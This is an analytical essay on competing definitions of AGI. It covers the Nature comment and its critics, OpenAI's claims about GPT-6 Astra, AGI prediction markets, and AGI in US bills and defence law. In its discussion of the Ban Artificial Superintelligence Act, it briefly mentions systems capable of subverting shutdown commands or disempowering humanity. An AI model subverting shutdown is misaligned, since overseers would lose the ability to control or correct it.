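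They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test demands. The second is gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged in early 2026 that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

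This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be flawless. But a mathematics medal is weaker evidence of other abilities when a model wins it than when a teenager does, for the same reason that human cognitive tests are hard to interpret when machines take them. So asking for more evidence from a model isn't necessarily a double standard.

The academics also argue that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy, a body or fast learning. They concede that language models don't form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer accurately when asked. They say that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. A system could therefore be AGI by their standard but not by OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly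 autonomous".

### Objections to the comment

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour. A large enough look-up table could contain a good answer to every possible question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be impossible to build. Even for 100-word questions using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, it would need up to 10³⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because his point is about the concept of intelligence.

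Maudlin is right that intelligence can't consist of giving good answers. But the academics mostly treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the size of the lookup table matters to that evidence. A real system that answers well must be doing something other than looking up every answer, and its behaviour can help show what it is doing. Maudlin's better argument is that behaviour is weaker evidence when people have deliberately imitated it. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit by sight, but they should look harder if they know that many people have been making realistic fakes. Engineers trained language models to produce humanlike text, so that text deserves the same caution.

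Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that the comparison between people and models is unfair for another reason. He writes that we know how language models work because people designed them to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence, whereas we have no such explanation for human behaviour. But this argument depends on our ignorance of the brain. If neuroscientists one day explained every human answer in terms of cells and chemistry, people would still be intelligent.

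Other critics thought the comment changed its meaning of AGI partway through. Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that it first defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls the expectation of a body an anthropocentric bias, although some human abilities involve moving one. He says an alien communicating by radio might be intelligent without having every ability in the opening definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, similarly objects that the academics slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If the first phrase means broad competence and the second means roughly human-level ability at everything, evidence for one does not establish the other.

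The longest reply was *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores. In one experiment they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but a test that scored only the verdicts would not have shown how differently they handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if told the evidence was uncertain.

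That is a good reason to distrust benchmarks, but AGI has not always been defined as the *Nature* comment defines it. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited described AGI as software that solves "a variety of problems in a variety of different domains" and controls itself, with its own worries and feelings. This definition is stricter about autonomy than the *Nature* comment's and arguably looser about ability, since it doesn't mention human-level performance.

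In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's mathematical results because the results mostly recombined known techniques to solve problems that were sometimes obscure rather than deep. That description fit the results of early 2026 better than it fits current ones. Their broader criticism about AI's reliability in unfamiliar conditions doesn't depend on the mathematical results.

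### What OpenAI's leaders said about Astra

OpenAI's leaders began talking about AGI before they released GPT-6 Astra. 董's *OpenAI押注Astra* (roughly, "OpenAI bets on Astra") summarises a TIME article published on 26 August. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI, but said it wasn't quite there yet. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company had come 80% of the way.

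At about this time, Altman also called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Brockman went further than Altman when he briefed reporters about Astra on 3 September. He left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes this remark and links to TechCrunch's report. Brockman also told the reporters that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model".

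When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had already described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

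Brockman answered yes when speaking for himself, but neither yes nor no when asked about the company. Altman, by contrast, had told TIME that OpenAI wasn't quite there yet. They might have had different definitions, or Altman might have changed his mind in the intervening weeks. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

News reports disagreed about whether the claim that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI or from Greg Brockman. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "isn't officially calling this AGI" and attributed the belief to Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, also named him rather than the company. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described Astra as a model that "the company says likely marks the onset" of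 AGI, and used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributed the slogan to OpenAI in her headline but the belief to Brockman in her text.

By 6 September the news aggregator Kagi News (2026) was reporting that OpenAI had said Astra "had crossed the threshold" of AGI, again with the charter's definition. Within three days, news coverage had turned Brockman's opinion about a fuzzy concept into a claim by OpenAI that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. No one quoted from the briefing made that claim. OpenAI's launch page for Astra did not even include a score on GDPval, the company's own test of paid work.

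As evidence, Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed, and its score on ARC-AGI-3, the unfamiliar games described earlier. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra couldn't. Such failures would show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI has to match every human ability, but many definitions allow some gaps.

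Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney had a different reason for not believing that Astra had achieved AGI. She argued that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That justifies rejecting the claim only as unproven, and it would equally justify rejecting a confident denial.

### Would the announcement markets pay out?

Some people had bet on what OpenAI would say. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, both offer announcement markets, which pay out if a company says it has AGI, whether or not it does. Brockman's remarks show that announcements can be vague too, even though betting on a public statement seems to avoid the problem of defining AGI.

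ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules of a Polymarket market that resolves Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The main source for resolving the market is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket gives the rules a C for clarity, partly because they don't cover what happens if the two conflict.

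Kalshi's market on whether *any* company will announce AGI is stricter. The company must officially announce, and explicitly state, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, according to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the market's listing in Solflare's cryptocurrency app. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. The table below applies both sets of rules to Brockman's words.

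| Brockman's words | Polymarket | Kalshi (any company) |
|---|---|---|
| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Arguable: he is an official representative, but he was giving a personal opinion | Probably not: the company did not announce it |
| "I think it might be about this model" | No: "might" is not an announcement | No |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably not: this names a period, not an achievement | No: it doesn't state that OpenAI has AGI |

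Traders who bet on Yes could argue that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at an official briefing that the company had reached AGI, and those who bet on No could reply that he refused the chance to declare it formally. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, supports the case for No. He compares Brockman's "era" to the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked most of what today's can do, and says that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI. The case for No is stronger under both sets of rules, though not overwhelming under Polymarket's. A "consensus of credible reporting" would not help much, since the reports disagreed.

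Before the launch, traders thought an announcement in 2026 was unlikely. The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on Polymarket and Kalshi in late 2025. Polymarket's odds were 12% on 3 June 2026, after about $78,000 of total trading. Kalshi also has a market on OpenAI alone, which accepts only OpenAI as its source. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reported that market's April odds as 15% for an announcement before 2027 and 44% for one before 2030. In June, the market covering any company had odds of 71% for an announcement before 2030.

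There seems to be no public record of how these prices moved after Brockman's briefing, or of any of the markets settling because of it. Polymarket's market runs until 31 December 2026, so a clearer statement from OpenAI before then could still settle it.

The prices are weak evidence of whether OpenAI will have AGI, because they also reflect whether traders expect it to say so. That depends on its lawyers, its marketing and its rivals. Traders can therefore agree on a price while disagreeing about AGI. Suppose one trader sees a 50% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by the deadline. She puts the chance of an announcement at 20% if it does and 4% if it doesn't, so her overall chance of an announcement is 50% × 20% + 50% × 4%, or 12%. Another trader sees only a 2% chance of AGI, but puts the chance of an announcement at 50% if it arrives and about 11% if it doesn't, which also gives about 12%.

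Kalshi's any-company market even more clearly measures announcements of AGI, since a laboratory that built AGI without announcing it would not satisfy the rules. The rules cover every publicly traded company, so a shoe manufacturer could satisfy them by officially announcing that its customer-service chatbot had achieved AGI, provided the listed news sources confirmed the announcement.

### Learning new skills

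None of these announcements refers to the influential definition of intelligence that François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Chollet objects that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data.

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game. Ana wins 80% of her games after playing 10 hands, and Ben reaches the same level after 10,000. A test of their final skill would rate them equally. Chollet's definition of intelligence rates Ana much higher, provided she hadn't already played a very similar game. Under this definition, a measure of intelligence must account for what the learner already knew and how much practice they needed.

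The *Nature* comment takes the opposite view in its example of the two chess masters. It is right that the slow learner and the fast one are equally good at chess. But if both now took up Go, most people would expect the fast learner to be better at it after a month, and Chollet wants to measure that difference. His definition of AGI, as Helen Toner quotes it, is a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

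The ARC puzzles put this idea into practice by giving tasks that are easy for people but hard to prepare for. Critics usually say the puzzles may measure only a talent for ARC puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and ordinary people solve them, so a system that fails them must lack something. That reply was strong when AI did badly, but it is less helpful now that AI does well, because succeeding at small games doesn't show that a system could quickly learn a language or a trade.

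### One claim, several verdicts

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones compared what different kinds of AGI definition imply about the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He put the claim together from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and no one person had made it in exactly those words.

He first rated the definitions for how well they could settle a public dispute. He asked whether each one offers a usable test, requires breadth, states whether a system must act autonomously, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps the same meaning over time. He rated each answer low, partial or high, and did not combine the ratings into a total. Separately, he recorded who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, and who can challenge or revise it.

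Then he applied the definitions to the claim. The middle column below gives his results, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The last column covers the models of late 2026.

| Kind of definition | Aguilera Briones's verdict | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: outperforms people on chosen tasks | Can pass, if people accept the tasks as broad enough | Still passes, more easily |
| Ability levels: Google DeepMind's grid | Fails: "Emerging" only | Unknown: no published rating of a current model |
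| Psychometric: Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails: uneven profile, with very weak memory storage | Probably fails, but no official score since GPT-5 |
| Skill acquisition: Chollet | Fails: about 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | Undecided: scores are now high, but there is no pass mark |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour | Fails if AI must have taken over most work; undecided if it only has to be able to |

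He also included a sixth position, which holds that there is no single right definition of AGI, and which therefore gives no verdict.

He argues that the claim sounds convincing because it combines "well-educated adult" from the demanding psychometric definition with "many tasks" from the easy performance one. If a job requires both French and accounting, a candidate who is better at French than most accountants may still be unable to do the accounts. Similarly, a model may write better than most graduates but be unable to remember what a user told it the day before.

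The claim meets a performance definition, which is also the kind he rated lowest, with a partial rating for its test and low ratings for everything else. These ratings count less against performance definitions than they seem to, because he wrote this one himself and left the tasks and the comparison group open, while for the other kinds he rated published definitions. A performance definition that fixed both in advance would deserve better ratings.

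A single author chose the definitions, wrote the claim, did all the rating and reached all the verdicts. He acknowledges this and calls for independent raters. He found the same mismatch when he grouped the definitions a second way, but he chose that grouping too. Readers can check the verdicts on particular definitions against published scores, so those verdicts are easier to trust than the ratings.

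The scores for skill acquisition have changed most. The 24% came from the best entry in a 2025 competition, and later models have done far better on both ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions, which comes closer to measuring how efficiently it learns. Aguilera Briones wrote that the claim failed independently under two demanding definitions. By late 2026, there was still clear evidence against the claim only under the psychometric definition, and that evidence was about an older model.

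The verdict from psychometric tests may also depend on whether testers let the model use notes stored outside it, since 董 relays a report that OpenAI designed Astra to work for days or weeks and to remember a user's corrections.

### Why the definitions come apart

Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023, attributes the wide differences between such verdicts to uneven progress. When AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI, it hardly mattered which definition people used. Since then, some abilities have improved faster than others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

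Suppose one definition of AGI requires a score of 80 in mathematics and writing, and a second also requires 80 in memory. A system starts at 40 in all three. If each score rises by 10 points a year, the system meets both definitions after four years. If mathematics and writing rise by 20 points a year and memory by only 5, it meets the first definition after two years and the second after eight. During the six years between, two people using different definitions could look at the same scores and correctly disagree about whether the system is AGI.

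Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away but has no clear edge from inside. In her view, today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some definitions of AGI and well short of others. She thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

Her argument explains some of the disagreement over the *Nature* comment. The academics care most about abilities that have improved quickly, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues care about reliability in unfamiliar conditions, where progress has been slower. If reliability catches up, that dispute should fade. Maudlin's objection would remain, because he doesn't think good performance, however broad, is enough.

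Toner would rather people named the specific change they expect, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific claim about Astra to TIME. According to 董, Pachocki said it could take a research paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiments in OpenAI's own code and return the results, which used to take a human researcher a week. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's code to check this, and they might disagree about how good the results had to be, but they would know what to test, which they don't with Brockman's claim that "we're there".

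## Who gains and who loses from an open definition

Brockman took little risk when he said that OpenAI was "there", because nobody could test the claim. Critics often suspect that AI companies leave AGI undefined for this reason. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce its arrival, and that this timing can move valuations and start or delay regulation. He adds that a definition is harder to trust as a public standard when its author profits from it, as with a safety standard that a company has written for itself, though this doesn't make the definition false.

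### Who has benefited and who has paid

An open definition lets developers announce a target now and decide later what counts as hitting it. In autumn 2025, Altman and Pachocki said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, they would "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. But the open definition has also hurt OpenAI by helping Musk argue in court that GPT-4 was already AGI, since the charter contained no test that clearly ruled it out.

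The word "AGI" probably helps companies recruit staff and raise money. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI keeps raising capital on the promise of AGI while its chief executive questions whether the term is useful. This is evidence that the promise is valuable, but it doesn't show that the vagueness of the promise is valuable, since a company with a precise and impressive target might raise just as much.

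For years, a declaration that AGI had been reached could have ended Microsoft's rights as OpenAI's partner. Microsoft may have given up its exclusive role as OpenAI's computing supplier partly to reduce that risk.

Critics can always find something that AI still can't do, as Walsh expected people to do with Astra. But an open definition also makes their job harder. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that sceptics risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. A critic who shows that no robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen has shown that AI fails the test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That failure is no evidence against a claim based on DeepMind's levels, which exclude physical tasks.

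A loose term makes it easier for people worried about AI safety to form a coalition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who support the bill. A researcher at OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, while an engineer at Google DeepMind considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Until someone has to write the law, they can back the same ban without agreeing on a forecast or on exactly what superintelligence is.

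Forecasters mostly lose. The traders in RemNi's markets had already placed their bets when moderators chose what the question meant.

An open definition gives regulators flexibility but makes it harder for them to check compliance. In *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual US defence act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe both effects in a provision on assessing the Pentagon's AI models. They find it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds, because these date quickly and are hard to change once they are law. But Congress also left terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which could make it difficult for lawmakers to judge the Pentagon's progress.

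The public has little say in any of these definitions and usually learns about them from news summaries. Some of those summaries reported Brockman's personal opinion about Astra as an announcement by OpenAI.

### Benefit, intention and persistence

The charge that AGI is kept vague for someone's benefit combines three claims: that someone benefits from the vagueness, that someone intends it, and that it persists because of the benefit. Imagine a confusing signpost that sends lost drivers past a café. Counting the customers would show that the café benefits. A letter from the owner asking the council not to repair the sign, for example, would show that the owner wants it left as it is. But the letter might have had no influence, so showing that the sign stays confusing because of the café would require evidence that the council would otherwise have fixed it.

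There is good evidence that some parties benefit from an open definition of AGI, but weaker evidence that anyone has kept it open for that reason. Altman and Pachocki deliberately avoided defining AGI because, they said, no definition would satisfy everyone, which is true. Goldman suspected that OpenAI had left AGI off its five-level scale to keep its options open, and she may be right. The 2026 trial made contracts and internal documents public, but none seems to show anyone at OpenAI proposing to keep the definition loose for gain.

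The claim that vagueness persists because people profit from it is the hardest to support, and some of the evidence counts against it. According to Aguilera Briones, a survey about two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, long before billions of dollars depended on the word. He compares intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms used both to describe and to praise, such as "democracy", so competent speakers can go on disagreeing about them however much evidence they share.

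Since April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their contract have not depended on AGI. If the contract had been keeping OpenAI's public definition vague, the company could have sharpened it after that. But four months later Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept", which suggests that the contract may not have been the reason for the vagueness.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote a figure of about $100 billion into their agreement when money depended on the definition of AGI. A company that can give its investors a number could also give the public one, even if many people disliked it. Most likely, the term was vague to begin with, and nobody with the power to set a public definition has had much reason to do so. This explanation is less sinister than the usual charge that developers keep the term vague on purpose, though they still benefit from the vagueness.

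### Do new definitions follow deals or discoveries?

The timing of OpenAI's changes to its definition of AGI might help show whether they are self-interested or honest. Changes made for commercial reasons should happen around the time of deals and lawsuits, while changes made because OpenAI has learned something about AI should follow new capabilities.

| New wording or claim | Commercial or legal event nearby | New model nearby |
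|---|---|---|
| July 2019: mastery "to the world-expert level" | Microsoft's first investment, in the same announcement | GPT-2, five months earlier |
| February 2023: "generally smarter than humans" | Another Microsoft investment, a month earlier | ChatGPT, three months earlier |
| February 2025: human level "in many fields" | $40 billion funding round, seven weeks later | o3, seven weeks earlier |
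| April 2026: principles without a definition | New Microsoft terms and the start of the Musk trial, both a day later | GPT-5.5, the same month |
| September 2026: "I do think we're there" | A product launch, the same day | GPT-6 Astra, the same day |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so the dates fit either explanation. A company this busy will also produce many coincidences. Suppose it has eight major deals, lawsuits or launches a year, scattered at random, and a new wording looks suspicious if it appears within two weeks of one. Each event then covers about 4 of the year's 52 weeks, so a wording published on a random day would look suspicious 1 − (48/52)⁸, or about 47%, of the time. Three of the five cases in the table look suspicious by this test. Chance alone would produce three or more about 45% of the time.

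Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue once a panel verified AGI. That incentive ended in April 2026. If it had driven OpenAI's public statements, the company should have been more eager to claim AGI before then than afterwards, but its president made his claim after the incentive had gone. This counts against the simplest accusation, that the money drove OpenAI's statements. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because OpenAI's lawyers may have discouraged casual claims while the contract still depended on the word.

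In an older example, a 2023 paper known as "Sparks of AGI", Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but still incomplete version of AGI. Interconnects points out that this argument went against Microsoft's interests, because the company stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Calling GPT-4 "incomplete" limited that risk, but a company trying to protect its licence would have been very unlikely to commission the paper.

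To revise a definition honestly, an institution should say what it is replacing and why, and apply the new standard even when the result is unwelcome. DeepMind met the first condition when it renamed level 4 without changing the percentile. OpenAI came close in a March 2025 post, quoted by The Decoder, in which it explained that it "used to view" AGI as a sudden moment and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the contract that OpenAI signed seven months later, in which important rights depended on a single declaration. The two are compatible, since a contract can set a threshold within a gradual process, but a company that believes AGI will arrive gradually has even more reason to state its threshold.

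### Definitions and values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a different criticism, which would apply even if every definition were precise. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. A doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body, but also relies on a view of which conditions are bad to have. Similarly, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

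The charter's definition favours economically valuable work. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, made a similar choice in 2005 when he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The DeepMind team wanted its tests to include things people value for non-economic reasons, even if those were harder to measure, but it left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that omission puzzling, because physical tasks are no harder to test. They think such choices influence which systems people build.

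They doubt that anyone could avoid value judgements, and they don't regard them as a flaw. They object when developers present these judgements as purely technical, and when only large companies make them. They want more people involved in deciding what kinds of machine intelligence are worth pursuing. A sharper definition would not be enough. Suppose one definition requires a system to do 90% of paid office work and another requires it to provide 90% of the care that families give at home. Testers could establish whether a system met each definition, but people would still disagree about which system should be called AGI.

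Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of co-authors took the argument further in a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus and that researchers should pursue more specific goals.

One reply is that definitions of AGI differ because general ability has several dimensions, not because people have different values. Two people with identical values might choose to measure different dimensions, such as breadth, depth, learning speed or autonomy. Aguilera Briones similarly describes the definitions from DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet as three quantities rather than three estimates of one. This explains why the measurements differ, but anyone who wants a single yes or no still has to make a value judgement about how much each dimension counts, since no experiment could show that long-term memory storage,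 for example, deserves exactly ten points in a hundred.

Another reply is that a precise definition can do harm if it comes too early. Basumallik and colleagues give an example from the same provision on the Pentagon's AI models, which defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. An official can check this easily, but some of the most powerful systems may be open to too few people to qualify.

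The people who write precise definitions can also benefit from them. Microsoft and OpenAI had money at stake in the reported profit test, and Chollet's definition makes his own puzzles look important. But bias is easier to find in a precise definition. Anyone can recalculate GPT-5's score with different weights, which isn't possible with a definition like "generally smarter than humans".

### What the superintelligence bill would ban

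A vague definition is much more harmful when someone can go to prison under a law that uses it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day Brockman briefed reporters on Astra. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in a wide range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

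A system could meet this definition of superintelligence by matching human ability, although the term normally means something far beyond it. The definition is close to Altman's 2025 description of AGI, which required human-level performance in many fields. Anyone who accepts the argument in *Nature* that current models already have human-level intelligence would have good reason to think that the ban covers those models.

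Two other accounts of the bill set a higher standard than the summary. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Cappelletti's report for AP uses "exceeds". A system that exactly equalled people would be illegal under the summary's wording but not under the other two, unless it had another ability the bill forbids. None of the three specifies which humans the system would be compared with.

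According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are developing now.

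This objection is strong, though it depends on how a court would read "automate". A short script that starts training runs overnight automates a little AI research, and presumably the sponsors don't want to ban it. If the word covers only automation of the whole process, current models may fall outside the ban. "Greatly accelerate" is no clearer. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Even Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great".

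The sponsors might reply that they mean to cover existing systems, since they also want to pause advanced AI development. According to their summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. That suggests they expected developers to keep some systems after removing their forbidden traits. Even so, an engineer needs to know in advance which systems are illegal, because the maximum sentence is 20 years and, according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

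Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining, according to Reason.

### AGI in defence law

Congress has put AGI into law without defining it. Senator Mike Rounds's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), introduced in July, proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon and defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise version of the annual defence act included a very similar committee. The provision became law on 18 December as Section 1535.

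The law renames the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) uses "artificial general intelligence" four times but does not define it. It defines "innovation ecosystem", which it uses once.

The omission matters less than it would in a criminal law, because the committee can start work without deciding exactly where AGI begins. It has to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. The omission may become a problem when the committee delivers its report, due by 31 January 2027. A plan for modestly improved chatbots could satisfy the law, as could one for machines that outperform every general, and Congress would have no agreed definition of AGI on which to base an objection. Basumallik and colleagues found no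 public sign by the end of June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the deadline was 1 April.

In June 2026, two members of the House offered amendments to the next defence act, both titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Harrigan (2026) kept the term AGI and defined it by comparison with human experts. Foushee (2026) avoided the term and defined "advanced" AI by the amount of computation used to train it, or by its test scores.

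| Text | Status | Term | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, July 2025 | Bill introduced | AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence on most cognitive tasks |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Law | AGI | None |
| Harrigan, June 2026 | Amendment offered | AGI | Match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains |
| Foushee, June 2026 | Amendment offered | Advanced AI system | More than 10²³ operations in training, or benchmark thresholds set by the defense secretary |

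Harrigan's list of domains supports the argument about values. It includes chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber offence and persuasion, which naturally concern a defence department but would be an odd summary of human intelligence. It also includes "model autonomy" and "self-improvement", which have no human experts in the ordinary sense. The amendment would also have the Pentagon write its own "internal" definitions of AGI tiers, so outsiders might never see the standard.

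Foushee's figure of 10²³ operations is easier to apply, because a developer can calculate how much computation it used, but it is a poor guide to ability. GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times that much, so the definition would cover a model that is no longer considered advanced. A 2025 Senate bill, as summarised by Congress Docket, sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times higher.

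Foushee's procedure is more useful than her number. The Pentagon would have to set criteria, a standard of evidence and a testing protocol before the defense secretary could ban it from using a system on the grounds that the system threatened human control. The developer would get notice and a chance to respond, and officials would have to reassess their decisions at least every two years. People who disagreed about whether the system was intelligent could still follow this procedure, and they would know who decides and how to challenge the result.

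### What companies tell investors

Vagueness can protect a company under American securities law. The law can make a company liable for false statements about matters important to investors, but courts usually treat vague boasts as "puffery", on which no reasonable investor would rely. "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably vague enough to count as puffery. Claiming that Astra outperforms people at more than half of all paid work would be much riskier, because an investor could ask for the evidence.

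Investors need a definition of AGI when payments depend on whether a company has built it. Suppose a company owes a partner $6 billion a year until it builds AGI. If one investor expects that to happen in 2028 and another in 2032, their estimates of the total bill differ by $24 billion, even if they agree about what the company's models will be able to do each year.

A narrower milestone can reduce this problem without removing it. In its amended November 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Investors can tell what kind of progress the milestone concerns, but they have to rely on Anthropic's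 forecast to know that the company has reached it.
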